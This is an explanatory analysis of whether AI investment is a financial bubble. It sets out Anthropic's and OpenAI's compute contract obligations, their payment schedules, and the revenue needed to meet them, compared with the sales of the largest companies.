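# Is AI investment a financial bubble? Testing the claim by comparing compute commitments with revenue

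## What the bubble claim says and the terms needed to test it

A financial bubble, in everyday speech, is a period in which people pay more for an asset than it will ever earn them. Since 2025, economists, investors and journalists have argued about whether investment in artificial intelligence is one. The argument centres on the frontier AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the cases to watch because, unlike Google, neither has an older business to fall back on. Both rent most of the computers their models run on and have signed contracts to rent far more.

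One such contract revived talk of a bubble in September 2025. OpenAI had agreed to buy $300bn of computing capacity over five years from Oracle, a software and cloud company, according to Nolan's *Why OpenAI’s $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the ‘AI bubble’* (2025). A year later, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must file in the United States before they offer shares to the public. In an amended version, Anthropic reported $900.9bn of purchase and lease obligations through 2045, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6bn, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

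The bubble claim, in its simplest form, is that the laboratories owe many times their yearly revenue. Their revenue must therefore grow to a size that few companies, if any, have ever reached, or someone will lose the money.

The economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, make the bubble claim about the cloud companies that build the data centres. They compared their own estimate with several others and found that all were close, putting the additional AI revenue these companies need by 2030 to justify their spending at between $2.4tn and $3.0tn a year. That is five to six times what the companies make from AI now.

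The main reply to the bubble claim is that running the models for customers brings in more than it costs, and that revenue is growing fast enough to catch up with total costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives the figures that defenders of this view rely on. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6bn and spent $5.6bn on computing. Its revenue for the first half of the year was 14 times that of a year earlier.

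Both sides can have their facts right. A company can earn two dollars for every dollar of computing it uses this year and still have promised to buy more computing in 2029 than it will have customers for. The disagreement is over a forecast, namely how long growth of this kind lasts. Anthropic does not commit itself. Of its revenue, the company wrote in the filing that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all", as IANS reported. (Companies write such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the sentence is weak evidence of pessimism.)

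### Where a customer's dollar goes

Suppose an accounting firm pays Anthropic one dollar for Claude's work on its books. At the proportions of the second quarter of 2026, about 48 cents of that dollar went on computing and 44 cents on salaries, sales and everything else. About 8 cents remained as operating profit, based on the results in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The split varies a good deal, and one quarter later the profit had become a loss of about 3 cents. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0bn of computing rented on short contracts, at a much higher price than it pays on long ones, and a $2.0bn non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn that quarter.

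Most of the 48 cents goes to cloud companies, which own data centres and rent out the machines inside them. The largest (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) are called hyperscalers. Part of the rent covers electricity, staff and profit, and the rest pays back the cost of the building and its equipment. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. If the whole 48 cents went towards that cost, about 38 cents would reach equipment makers, but the actual amount is lower because some of the rent goes to running costs and profit.

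Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, is the biggest of those makers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites its revenue for one quarter of 2026 as $81.6bn, including $75.2bn from data centres. The total is more than six times what Anthropic collected from all its customers in the second quarter. Nvidia sells to the whole industry, so the two figures do not have to match, but the gap gives a fair idea of how much more money goes to chipmakers than comes in from AI customers.

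The reason is that the cloud company pays for the chips first, often before the accounting firm has become a customer, and then collects rent for years. The customer's dollar therefore replaces money that somebody has already spent. If that dollar never arrives, the chip maker still has its payment, and the cloud company or the laboratory bears the shortfall. Bernstein and Cummings point out that some money also moves in the opposite direction, because Nvidia and some of the hyperscalers have invested large sums in the laboratories, which are also their customers.

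Long contracts bind the laboratory to the cloud company. Anthropic cannot cancel 70%, by value, of the agreements that Tully counted in its filing. A laboratory has reason to sign such contracts because they are cheaper, as the third quarter showed, and because computing capacity must be arranged early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a data centre takes one to two years to build and reserve (Fortune, 2026). A laboratory that waits for customers before signing will therefore lack the capacity to serve them when they arrive.

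Anthropic's customers have promised much less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of the company's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use. Many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Sales that customers have already locked in are called remaining performance obligations. They consist of payments received for service not yet delivered and amounts under non-cancellable contracts not yet booked as revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026). In June 2026 they totalled about $10.8bn, or a little over one cent for each dollar of the $900.9bn in promised purchases.

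The ratio looks worse than it is because a company can reasonably make long-term commitments without advance orders if it can estimate demand. A supermarket, for example, can sign a twenty-year lease because it knows roughly how many people live nearby. The mismatch becomes dangerous when a company sizes its commitments for demand that doesn't yet exist. Kahn adds that Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering businesses lower prices if they sign for several years with a fixed minimum.

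### The terms, with small examples

The AI industry uses *compute* to mean computing capacity, which consists of chips, the data centres that house them and the power they draw. A laboratory that rents 1,000 chips for a day buys 24,000 chip-hours of compute.

*Training* is the computation that produces a model, and *inference* is the running of a finished model to answer requests. If a laboratory runs 10,000 chips for three months to produce a new model, that is training, and no customer has yet paid for it. When the accounting firm then uses the model to check an invoice, some chips work on it for a few seconds. That is inference, which customers pay for. The reply to the bubble claim is most convincing for inference alone. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4bn, against $16.3bn of revenue. Sources differ on the company's other computing costs.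 Kahn puts research computing at $9.7bn, more than the $8.945bn that EconoTimes gives for all of the company's compute and infrastructure. On either figure, most of the compute spending went on developing models.

A *compute commitment* is a contract, usually for several years, under which a laboratory agrees to buy or lease compute. For example, a laboratory that agrees to rent $2bn of compute a year for five years has a commitment of $10bn. If the contract allows the laboratory to cancel 30% of that, the other $7bn is *non-cancellable*, and the laboratory must pay it even if the machines stand idle.

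*Capital expenditure* is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. If the cloud company spends $6bn on a data centre to serve the small laboratory, that $6bn is the cloud company's capital expenditure. The laboratory only rents, so it has none. This is how Anthropic could report capital expenditure of just $482m for half a year while it owed hundreds of billions. It has since begun to buy some chips itself, so the number should rise. A tally of "AI spending" from press reports that adds the $10bn contract to the $6bn data centre, for a total of $16bn, counts the same machines twice.

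Revenue needs the most care. *Recognised revenue* is the sales a company has booked for a past period under accounting rules. A customer who pays $12m in January for a year of service adds $1m of recognised revenue each month, while a customer who pays by use adds revenue as they use the service. *Run-rate revenue* is the pace of sales in a short recent period, scaled up to a year. Rijo reported that Anthropic's recognised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956bn, which gives a run-rate of $67.8bn when multiplied by four. But the company booked only about $35.3bn over the twelve months that ended with that quarter.

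Both numbers are correct, but the choice between them changes the bubble claim a great deal. The $900.9bn is about 196 times Anthropic's revenue for 2025, 26 times its revenue for the twelve months to September 2026, and 13 times its run-rate. "Many times its revenue" is true in each case. But all three ratios compare a sum due over about two decades with one year's sales, which is like comparing a household's whole mortgage with one year's pay. The ratios are a reason to look at the payment schedule, but they cannot show that the payments are unaffordable.

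### Overpricing, overbuilding and default

People who say AI is a bubble may mean any of three things, and they often shift between them during an argument.

*Overpricing* means that shares cost more than the company's future cash flows are worth. Suppose a laboratory will earn $50bn a year for its owners indefinitely, and investors want a 5% annual return. The company is then worth $1tn to them. If they pay $2tn, they have paid double its value, even if every data centre is full and the laboratory pays every bill on time. Tully makes the same distinction, saying that even if Anthropic's revenue comfortably exceeds its spending on compute, whether the company is worth close to $2tn is a separate and harder question.

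Testing for overpricing requires comparing the share price with forecasts of profit and the return that investors demand. A steep rise in price does not by itself show overpricing. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183bn in December 2025 to $965bn by June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but its revenue was also multiplying. After this fivefold rise, the price could be too high, about right, or still too low.

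*Overbuilding* means that companies have built more capacity than can earn back its cost. If a hyperscaler spends $10bn on a data centre and earns back $7bn, after running costs, before the chips are obsolete, it has lost $3bn. Its other businesses may be profitable enough to absorb the loss, and no laboratory need have missed a payment. Its shares need not have been overpriced either, if investors expected the waste and paid less for them. Wang and Chen write that a cloud company may build this way defensively, for fear of losing business customers and its partnerships with model developers. One can test for overbuilding by looking at how busy the chips are, what an hour on them rents for and how many years they stay useful.

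*Default* means that a buyer of compute cannot pay what it owes, and bad timing is enough to cause it. In remarks reported by Fortune, Amodei imagined buying enough compute for revenue of $1tn a year and then taking in $800bn. He said that nothing could save the company from bankruptcy, and that being wrong about the rate of growth by a single year would be enough to cause it.

In the same case, suppose the laboratory owes $10bn in 2028 and can raise only $8bn. It would have had $16bn in 2029, but nobody will lend it the missing $2bn, so it fails in 2028. A competitor takes over the data centre at the same rent because customers are still coming. The data centre earns back its cost, so there was no overbuilding. If the share price had allowed for a one-in-five chance of failure, investors lose their money but did not overpay, since a failure with those odds would be expected to happen one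 time in five.

Default risk depends on the payment schedule, the cancellation terms, the cash in hand and whether investors will supply more. Tully counts $122bn of cash and short-term investments at Anthropic. This is strong evidence against an early default, but it has almost no bearing on whether the shares are overpriced or the industry has too many data centres.

Bernstein and Cummings sketch how one of these troubles can bring on another. If the laboratories lose customers to much cheaper open-source models (models that anyone may download and run), demand for the hyperscalers' compute shrinks, and the stakes that some hyperscalers hold in the laboratories lose value at the same time. A default would then leave data centres empty, and share prices would fall. But each trouble can also occur without the others, so a good argument for one does not establish all three.

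The answer may also differ between parts of the AI supply chain. Wang and Chen treat chips, cloud platforms, data centres, models and applications as separate cases. As of May 2026, they saw bubble-like pricing in some, such as privately held model developers, and solid earnings in others, especially the leading chip makers. Their paper mostly describes how to test for a bubble rather than running the tests, so these findings are best treated as an informed judgement.

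### Why usefulness does not settle it

The bubble claim mostly doesn't depend on whether AI is useful, although much of the public debate is about that question. People who make the claim tend to agree. Bernstein and Cummings write that their worries do not make them doubt the technology's potential. Cummings expects it to produce trillions of dollars of profit eventually, "just not in this super-accelerated timeline" that the investments require.

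The first possibility is overpricing, which can occur even when the technology is valuable to its users. If the model saves the accounting firm $1,000 on a job, but several laboratories offer models that are about equally good, competition may push the price of that job down to $20. If the job costs $15 to run, the laboratory keeps $5, and its share price has to rest on that $5 rather than the $1,000 the user saves. Wang and Chen argue more generally that when the gains go to customers, suppliers' valuations may overstate what shareholders will get.

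Overbuilding means building more capacity than there is demand for, even if the product is useful. A town may find a bridge indispensable, but a second bridge beside it can still lose money if there is traffic for only one. A laboratory can also default on a contract even if customers would value its product, because it needs the money by the contract date and those customers might not come until a year later.

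Conversely, a crash in share prices or the bankruptcy of a large laboratory would not show that AI was worthless. Railways and the internet remained useful after investors lost money on them. AI's usefulness does rule out the easy case, in which nobody has a use for it, all three claims are true, and there is little left to test.

### The order of the tests

The test starts with how much the laboratories owe for compute, in which years, and how much of it they could still cancel. That schedule, together with an assumption about how much of its revenue a laboratory can spend on compute, gives the revenue it needs. The next step is to forecast whether revenue can grow to that level in time, which is where the two sides disagree. The test then checks whether serving customers is profitable, because growth does not help a company that loses money on each request.

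A laboratory that passes all of these tests will avoid default, but the data centres might still be a poor investment for whoever built them, so the earnings of buildings and chips need a separate test. It is possible to say who would bear a loss, and how large it might be, only after testing both. Market prices come late in the order because a price, or a fall like that of late 2026, is hard to interpret without some idea of what the companies can earn. The railway, telecoms and internet booms come last. Their outcomes are known, so they can show which of these tests would have given the right answer at the time.

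## What the compute contracts oblige the laboratories to pay

Press reports in the autumn of 2026 put Anthropic's compute commitments at about $518bn, $567bn, $630bn and $901bn. The totals differ because reporters added up different sets of contracts on different dates, and some included money that Anthropic may never have to pay. A payment schedule gives details that even a correct total leaves out: how much is due each year and how much of that the laboratory could still avoid.

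### Turning a total into a schedule

The first step is to sort the contracts by how hard they are to escape. Non-cancellable contracts are the most binding. Many of them are *take-or-pay* contracts, under which the laboratory pays for a minimum amount of capacity even if it doesn't use it. Some have a *true-up*, under which the laboratory pays for what it uses, plus the difference if that comes to less than the minimum.

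A laboratory can end other contracts by giving notice. Under these, it is committed to paying rent only until the earliest date it could leave, and that rent may be a small fraction of the amount in the headlines.

A conditional contract requires the laboratory to pay only if the supplier first does something, such as borrow money, find a building or obtain a permit. Once the supplier has done so, the laboratory can't use the condition to avoid paying.

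Plans that companies have only announced, in a press release or a letter of intent, usually create no debt until the parties sign a contract with a price.

After the sorting, each amount goes into the years in which it falls due. For compute, payments usually start when the supplier hands over the machines, which can be years after the signing. The least that a laboratory must pay in year *t* is then

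floor(*t*) = N(*t*) + X(*t*)

where N(*t*) is the non-cancellable amount due that year and X(*t*) is the rent on cancellable contracts up to the earliest exit. If every signed contract runs its course, the laboratory pays

full(*t*) = N(*t*) + C(*t*) + K(*t*)

where C(*t*) is the whole rent on the cancellable contracts and K(*t*) is the amount due on the conditional ones. Announced plans stay out of both sums.

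Suppose a small laboratory has a headline total of $40bn in compute commitments. $15bn is take-or-pay, at $3bn a year for five years. Another $12bn is a three-year lease at $4bn a year, which the laboratory can end on 90 days' notice after the first six months. A further $8bn is due only if a supplier finishes a data centre, at $2bn a year from the third year. The remaining $5bn has been announced in a press release but not contracted.

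The laboratory can leave the lease after about nine months, having paid $3bn. It must therefore pay at least $6bn in the first year and $3bn in each of the next four, or $18bn in all. If every signed contract runs to full term, it pays $7bn in each of the first two years, $9bn in the third, $5bn in each of the fourth and fifth, and $2bn in the sixth, or $35bn in all. A forecaster who thinks the data centre is unlikely to go ahead would forecast payments near the minimum.

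### Anthropic's contracts, sorted

Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments give enough detail to do much of this for a real company. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimums owed to the three big hyperscalers at $276.2bn, based on the amendment of 2 November. The largest chip leases are with Broadcom, a chip designer, and their size comes from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the figure for SpaceX, which rents out computers with Nvidia chips.

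| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | true-up if it spends less |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it; true-up if it spends less |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or blocks of capacity not yet delivered |
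| Broadcom (chip leases) | about $161.2bn in the September draft | five-year leases | only in case of default |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | through 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google's TPU chips, extra capacity | estimated $125bn to $150bn | 2028 to 2031 | outside the table of obligations |

If Anthropic bought only $100bn of compute from Google by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3bn in a true-up payment. Sean calculates that the minimums in the three hyperscalers' contracts come to roughly $34bn a year if spread evenly over the length of each contract. The actual payments will be less evenly spread because capacity arrives in blocks.

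Anthropic is obliged to pay much less than the full value of its SpaceX contracts because it can end them early. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, puts the first contract at $1.25bn a month until May 2029. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the two current agreements together cost about $3.1bn a month at full delivery. Anthropic can give 90 days' notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March, so it could leave one by early April and the other by the end of May.

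Counting from October 2026, Anthropic is committed to paying for about six months at $1.25bn a month and eight months at $1.85bn a month. The total is $22bn at most, less than a fifth of the $120.5bn. The rest is money Anthropic has already paid and compute it can choose to keep renting.

SpaceX can also give notice under the clause that lets Anthropic shed the cost. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the notice periods open well before much of Anthropic's longer-term capacity arrives. If SpaceX ended the contract, Anthropic could be short of machines in 2027 and would then have to find others quickly or turn customers away.

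Anthropic classes another $213.8bn of its commitments as less firm, Cape Fear Advisors report, citing the same amendment. Either a party already has the right to end these arrangements, or they start only if a supplier secures financing, facilities or regulatory approval. Lambda, a smaller cloud company, has yet to secure the lease on a facility, and $34.9bn of its contract ends if it fails to do so. Nscale, another smaller cloud company, has promised its "best efforts" to obtain financing. The deal with AMD, a chip designer, depends on terms of price, financing and capacity.

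Such conditions would help Anthropic if lenders lost faith in AI data centres generally. Suppliers like Lambda and Nscale might then be unable to borrow, and Anthropic's bill would shrink along with the market. (Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and competes with these suppliers, claimed in October that lenders had already stopped lending to most companies of this type.) But the conditions would not protect Anthropic if it alone lost customers after its suppliers had borrowed and built.

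### Why the totals range from $518bn to $901bn

The $518bn in the September draft is the sum of agreements with six partners. Besides $161.2bn for Broadcom, KSL gives $111.1bn for Google, $110bn for Amazon, $31.4bn for Microsoft, more than $20bn for AMD and up to $84.5bn for xAI, Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Reuters described the total as the least that Anthropic expected to spend. But it was not a true minimum, because it included the maximum for xAI, under contracts that Anthropic could mostly cancel with 90 days' notice.

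Forlini's $567bn adds $417bn of commitments to the high end of a $125bn to $150bn estimate for Google's chips, which Anthropic does not list among its obligations. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed for the $417bn on 31 December 2025, but this looks like a misreading, because *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) puts fixed or minimum purchase commitments at only $54.6bn on that date.

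The origin of the $630bn is less certain. Kahn counts at least $475bn of cloud commitments in the October filing, including Nscale and Lambda. Adding the Broadcom leases from the September draft gives $636bn, so the $630bn probably came from a similar sum.

Other readers of the October filing reached higher totals. Kahn estimated as much as $750bn by including chip leases, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated roughly $800bn. They had to add up the commitments themselves because Anthropic left its own total blank. Global Data Center Hub lists $265.6bn of purchase commitments at the end of June, $321.4bn of leases signed but not yet started, and about $245bn of minimum obligations from agreements made or amended after June. These add up to about $832bn, but they overlap, so the true total is lower.

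Anthropic supplied the missing figure a week later, with $895.4bn of purchase commitments and leases signed up to and after 30 September, Rijo reported. Eight days after that, the total was $900.9bn. It is the broadest of the four totals because it includes leases that have not begun, contracts signed in the autumn and terms of up to 20 years.

The date of each figure matters more than it would for an ordinary company, because estimates made a month apart by the same method would differ. Google's minimum alone rose from $111.1bn in the September draft to $114.5bn in the October filing and $121.3bn a week later.

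The largest total, $900.9bn, may be the least inflated by contract ceilings. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8bn in the twelve months after September 2026. Cape Fear Advisors assign $45.8bn of this to longer-term commitments and $4.3bn to the conditional or terminable group, which leaves about $19.7bn. Anthropic would owe SpaceX a similar amount, at most $22bn, if it left their contracts as early as it could. This suggests that Anthropic counts those contracts only up to the earliest exit. If so, the $900.9bn includes little of their $120.5bn ceiling, while the $518bn total included all of an earlier, smaller ceiling.

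The reported share of non-cancellable commitments also varies with the total used. Anthropic told investors in the draft that about 80% of the $518bn was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which is consistent with the $413.7bn attributed to the three hyperscalers and Broadcom. Tully put the share at 70% for the October filing. The same four suppliers make up 68% of the $636bn sum, with SpaceX, Lambda and Nscale in the remainder. In the amendment of 2 November, everything outside the $213.8bn group comes to $681.6bn, or 76%. About three-quarters of the commitments can therefore be called firm, but only on the November total.

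### What falls due, and when

In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic reported that $70.7bn was due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6bn before the end of 2030. EconoTimes adds that nearly all of the remaining commitments fall between 2031 and 2045. The $451.6bn almost certainly includes the $70.7bn, because the word "remaining" only makes sense if the larger figure covers payments from the start of the schedule.

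| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | about $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449bn | about $30bn |

If the $451.6bn excluded the first year, the average for the middle period would be $139bn a year instead of $117bn, which would raise the required revenue for the late 2020s by almost a fifth.

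Anthropic's annual payments rise over the period, which the averages don't show. Anthropic does not give a figure for each year, but a straight line fitted to the two figures it does give implies about $76bn in 2027, $98bn in 2028, $120bn in 2029 and $142bn in 2030. These amounts are illustrative, and the actual payments depend on when suppliers deliver. They are still a better starting point than dividing $900.9bn by the nineteen years to 2045, which gives $47bn a year, well below what is due even in the first twelve months.

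Anthropic's compute payments in the table drop to $30bn a year after 2030 because many of the contracts end around then. The chip leases last five years, and the Google and Microsoft minimums stop in 2033. A laboratory that is still in business in 2035 will need newer machines and will have signed contracts for them that do not exist today. The schedule is therefore a low minimum for the years after 2030, not a forecast.

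Partial tables can also understate the commitments. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one part of the November amendment lists longer-term commitments of $29.2bn in 2027 and $44.4bn in 2028. Each figure is less than half the straight-line estimate for that year because that part leaves out leases that have not started and deals signed after September.

Nearly all of the $895.4bn is for compute, in the sense of chips, data centres and power. Rijo quotes Anthropic as describing "substantially all" of it as related to compute and infrastructure. The reported figures don't divide the yearly sums between machines, buildings and electricity, so we can't assign the small remainder to particular years either.

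The earliest payments are also the hardest to escape. Only $4.3bn of the $69.8bn due in the first twelve months was conditional or terminable, so 94% was firm. Anthropic had enough to pay it, with $131.9bn of cash and short-term investments at the end of September by Sean's count, nearly twice the amount due. The payments that could cause trouble are those due from 2028 to 2030, which are larger. Today's cash would cover about one year of them.

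### OpenAI's announced totals

OpenAI's commitments are harder to sort because its best-known total came without a list of contracts. On 6 November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4tn over the next eight years.

The contracts that had public prices by then added up to about $610bn, or 44% of Altman's total. Besides the $300bn contract with Oracle, OpenAI had agreed to buy $250bn of cloud services from Microsoft, $38bn from Amazon over seven years and up to $22.4bn from CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company. Much of the rest seems to have consisted of agreements with the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. These were sized in gigawatts of power, so their total cost had to be estimated, and Nvidia's was a letter of intent. Some spending may also be counted twice, because chips from one of these agreements may end up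 in a data centre that OpenAI rents under another.

The Oracle contract looks much firmer than the total that includes it. When a buyer publishes no payment schedule, the seller's accounts are the next best evidence. Oracle reported in September 2025 that its remaining performance obligations, which include only binding contracts, had grown by $317bn in one quarter. If the contract's $300bn is spread evenly over five years, it comes to $60bn a year, nearly as much as Anthropic owes all its suppliers in the twelve months to September 2027.

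In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600bn of compute spending by 2030. This is less than half the earlier total of $1.4tn, but it covers a shorter period. The $1.4tn was spread over eight years, or $175bn a year, while $600bn over the five years from 2026 to 2030 is $120bn a year, about a third less. Even that may overstate the cut, because if spending under the $1.4tn plan were to grow every year, it would be below the $175bn average in the early years. Part of the difference between the totals is a real cut and part comes from the change of end date, but the totals alone don't show how much is due to each.

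The individual deals are better evidence of which plans were reduced or dropped. Nvidia had planned to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI as new data centres opened, but in February 2026 it agreed to invest $30bn instead. Bloomberg reported in March that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a plan to enlarge their site in Abilene, Texas. Both plans had been discussed or announced but not finally agreed. During the same period, OpenAI's binding contract with Amazon grew by $100bn, spread over eight years.

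Stargate, the $500bn building programme that OpenAI announced with partners in January 2025, is a plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with Oracle and the investment companies SoftBank and MGX, as KSL notes. Treating all $500bn as OpenAI's debt would overstate what it owes. Adding the $500bn to the Oracle contract would count Oracle's data centres for OpenAI twice, because they are part of Stargate.

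These few cases suggest that an announced total should count for much less than a contracted one, though they do not prove that signed contracts always hold. It's reasonable to leave an announced total out of the schedule until it has a price and a delivery date.

### Common errors in reading the totals

The most common error is to count the maximum a contract could cost as an amount the laboratory must pay. The SpaceX contracts cost about $37bn a year at full delivery, but Anthropic could stop paying by the middle of 2027. Treating them as a fixed cost through 2028 would add more to each year's total than the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

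Another error is to ignore when capacity arrives. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late. Its contract with Anthropic allows Anthropic to cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Such delays push payments into later years, but they help a laboratory only partly, because it also loses the sales it meant to make with the missing compute.

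A laboratory in difficulty can't get out of all its commitments, though people who defend the spending tend to assume it can. Anthropic has kept some freedom by committing to buildings early and choosing many of the chips later, but about three-quarters of the payments due after September 2027 fall outside the conditional or terminable group. A supplier might accept less from a customer who can't pay, but the supplier would then bear the loss, and the laboratory would in effect have defaulted on part of its debt.

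The longest contracts are among the strictest. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data-centre arrangements run for an initial 20 years, with take-or-pay payments and prices that rise every year. That is four times as long as the Broadcom chip leases. Anthropic also pays uncapped fuel costs for some gas-fired power plants, so a rise in gas prices could push its bill above the scheduled payments.

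## How much revenue the commitments require

A payment schedule becomes a revenue target once we know how much of each dollar of sales a laboratory can afford to spend on compute. If it can spend half, a compute bill of $100bn calls for revenue of $200bn. In general,

R(*t*) = B(*t*) / *s*

where R(*t*) is the required revenue in year *t*, B(*t*) is the compute bill for that year and *s* is the compute share. The share is what remains after everything else a laboratory has to pay for or wants to keep:

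*s* = 1 − *o* − *p*

Here *o* is the fraction of revenue spent on staff, sales and other non-compute costs, and *p* is the fraction the laboratory aims to keep as profit. If *o* is 35% and *p* is 15%, the compute share is 50%.

| Compute share | Revenue required for a $100bn bill | Left for other costs and profit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $250bn | $150bn |
| 50% | $200bn | $100bn |
| 70% | $143bn | $43bn |

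Judging by Anthropic's accounts, spending 50% of revenue on compute seems more realistic than spending 70%. Its other costs took about 44 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and, excluding the donation charge, about 33 cents in the third. It could therefore have broken even with a compute share of 56% in the second quarter and 67% in the third. A 50% share leaves room for a modest profit, while a 70% share would mean a small loss unless other costs fell below 30 cents.

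The actual share varies widely. Tully reports that Anthropic took in 67 cents for every dollar it spent on infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, a compute share of about 150%. Two quarters later the share was 48%, and in the third quarter of 2026 it rose to 58%, by Sean's count.

Amodei explained why in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his simplified example, a laboratory pays $100bn a year for compute. It uses half to train new models and half to serve customers, who pay $150bn. The compute share of revenue is therefore 67%, and the remaining $50bn is what Amodei calls profit, although the example leaves out staff costs. If demand is lower than expected, the laboratory still owes $100bn and uses the spare machines for research. If demand is higher, less compute is left for research and the compute share falls. A laboratory can aim for a compute share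 of 50%, but whether it reaches that target depends on customer demand.

Accounting rules also matter a little. Anthropic counts the full price of some sales made through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it keeps, according to *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026). Anthropic then records the partner's cut among its other costs, so it needs somewhat more reported revenue than OpenAI to pay the same compute bill.

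One more formula gives the growth needed to reach the target. To get from today's revenue R₀ to required revenue R in *n* years, a laboratory must multiply its revenue each year by

G = (R / R₀)^(1/*n*)

Going from $50bn to $200bn in two years means doubling every year. Over four years, growth of 41% a year is enough.

### Three bills compared with the largest companies

Amazon had the highest sales of any company in 2025, at $716.9bn (Selyukh, 2026, *Amazon dethrones Walmart as the world's biggest company by sales*). Walmart came second with $713.2bn in the year to January 2026. The table compares three compute bills with Amazon's sales. Two are averages of amounts in the payment schedules, and the third is hypothetical.

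| Compute bill | Average per year | Required at 40% | Required at 50% | Required at 70% | 50% case as a share of Amazon's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $451.6bn from October 2026 to the end of 2030 | $106bn | $266bn | $213bn | $152bn | 30% |
| OpenAI, announced $1.4tn over eight years | $175bn | $438bn | $350bn | $250bn | 49% |
| Hypothetical laboratory | $1tn | $2.5tn | $2tn | $1.43tn | 279% |

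Only the hypothetical laboratory would need more revenue than the largest companies have. Its compute bill alone exceeds Amazon's sales, so this is true whatever share of revenue it spends on compute. A laboratory that spent 50% of its revenue on compute would need more revenue than Amazon if its compute bill exceeded about $358bn a year. Anthropic's signed contracts are far below that.

Some serious estimates of compute bills run into the trillions of dollars, but they cover the whole industry. Amodei told Patel that the industry might be building around 300 gigawatts of capacity in 2029, at $10bn to $15bn a year for each gigawatt. Many companies would share the total of $3tn to $4.5tn a year, so dividing it by one laboratory's compute share would produce an enormous and meaningless revenue target.

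Comparing the laboratories with Amazon also makes the revenue they need look more modest, because Amazon's total includes the resale of many physical goods. Its cloud division, which sells computing, took in nearly $129bn in 2025, according to CNN's *Amazon overtakes Walmart to lead the world in sales*. Anthropic's $213bn is about 1.7 times that. So a laboratory can need much less revenue than Amazon and still have to build one of the largest technology businesses in the world within a few years.

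### What changes when the payments rise

Averages make the early years look too hard and the late years too easy. The straight-line estimate of Anthropic's payments gives a different target for each year:

| Year | Compute bill | Required revenue at 50% | Required revenue at 70% | Growth needed at either share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $76bn | $152bn | $109bn | – |
| 2028 | $98bn | $196bn | $140bn | 29% |
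| 2029 | $120bn | $240bn | $171bn | 22% |
| 2030 | $142bn | $284bn | $203bn | 18% |

The 2030 target of $284bn is a third higher than the $213bn average, but only 40% of Amazon's 2025 sales. To reach it, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 45% a year from the third-quarter run-rate of $67.8bn, or by 63% a year from the $35.3bn it booked over the twelve months to September 2026. The run-rate is the better starting point because the growth between the two figures has already happened.

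The revenue requirement is hardest to meet at the beginning. To take in $152bn in 2027, Anthropic would have to average more than twice its third-quarter pace over the whole year. After that, growth of less than 30% a year would be enough. A laboratory that spends more than 50% of its revenue on compute in 2027 would have a loss or a thin profit and need cash to get through the year, but it would not have defaulted.

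These targets cover only the contracts Anthropic had signed by November 2026. If its sales keep growing, it will sign more, and its bill for 2030 will be higher than $142bn. But it will know more about its customers when it signs those later contracts.

The rising path changes the result more for OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the company's February target was about $600bn by 2030, but that a July presentation puts compute and infrastructure at about $856bn for 2026 to 2030. Stan cautions that the two figures may not cover the same things. Still, $856bn over five years is $171bn a year, almost exactly the average under the old $1.4tn plan, so OpenAI seems to have reversed much of February's cut after about five months.

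Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put the company's 2026 compute spending at about $50bn. If that spending rises by the same amount each year and totals $856bn from 2026 through 2030, it reaches about $292bn in 2030. If compute takes 50% of revenue, OpenAI would need $585bn of revenue that year, equal to 82% of Amazon's 2025 sales.

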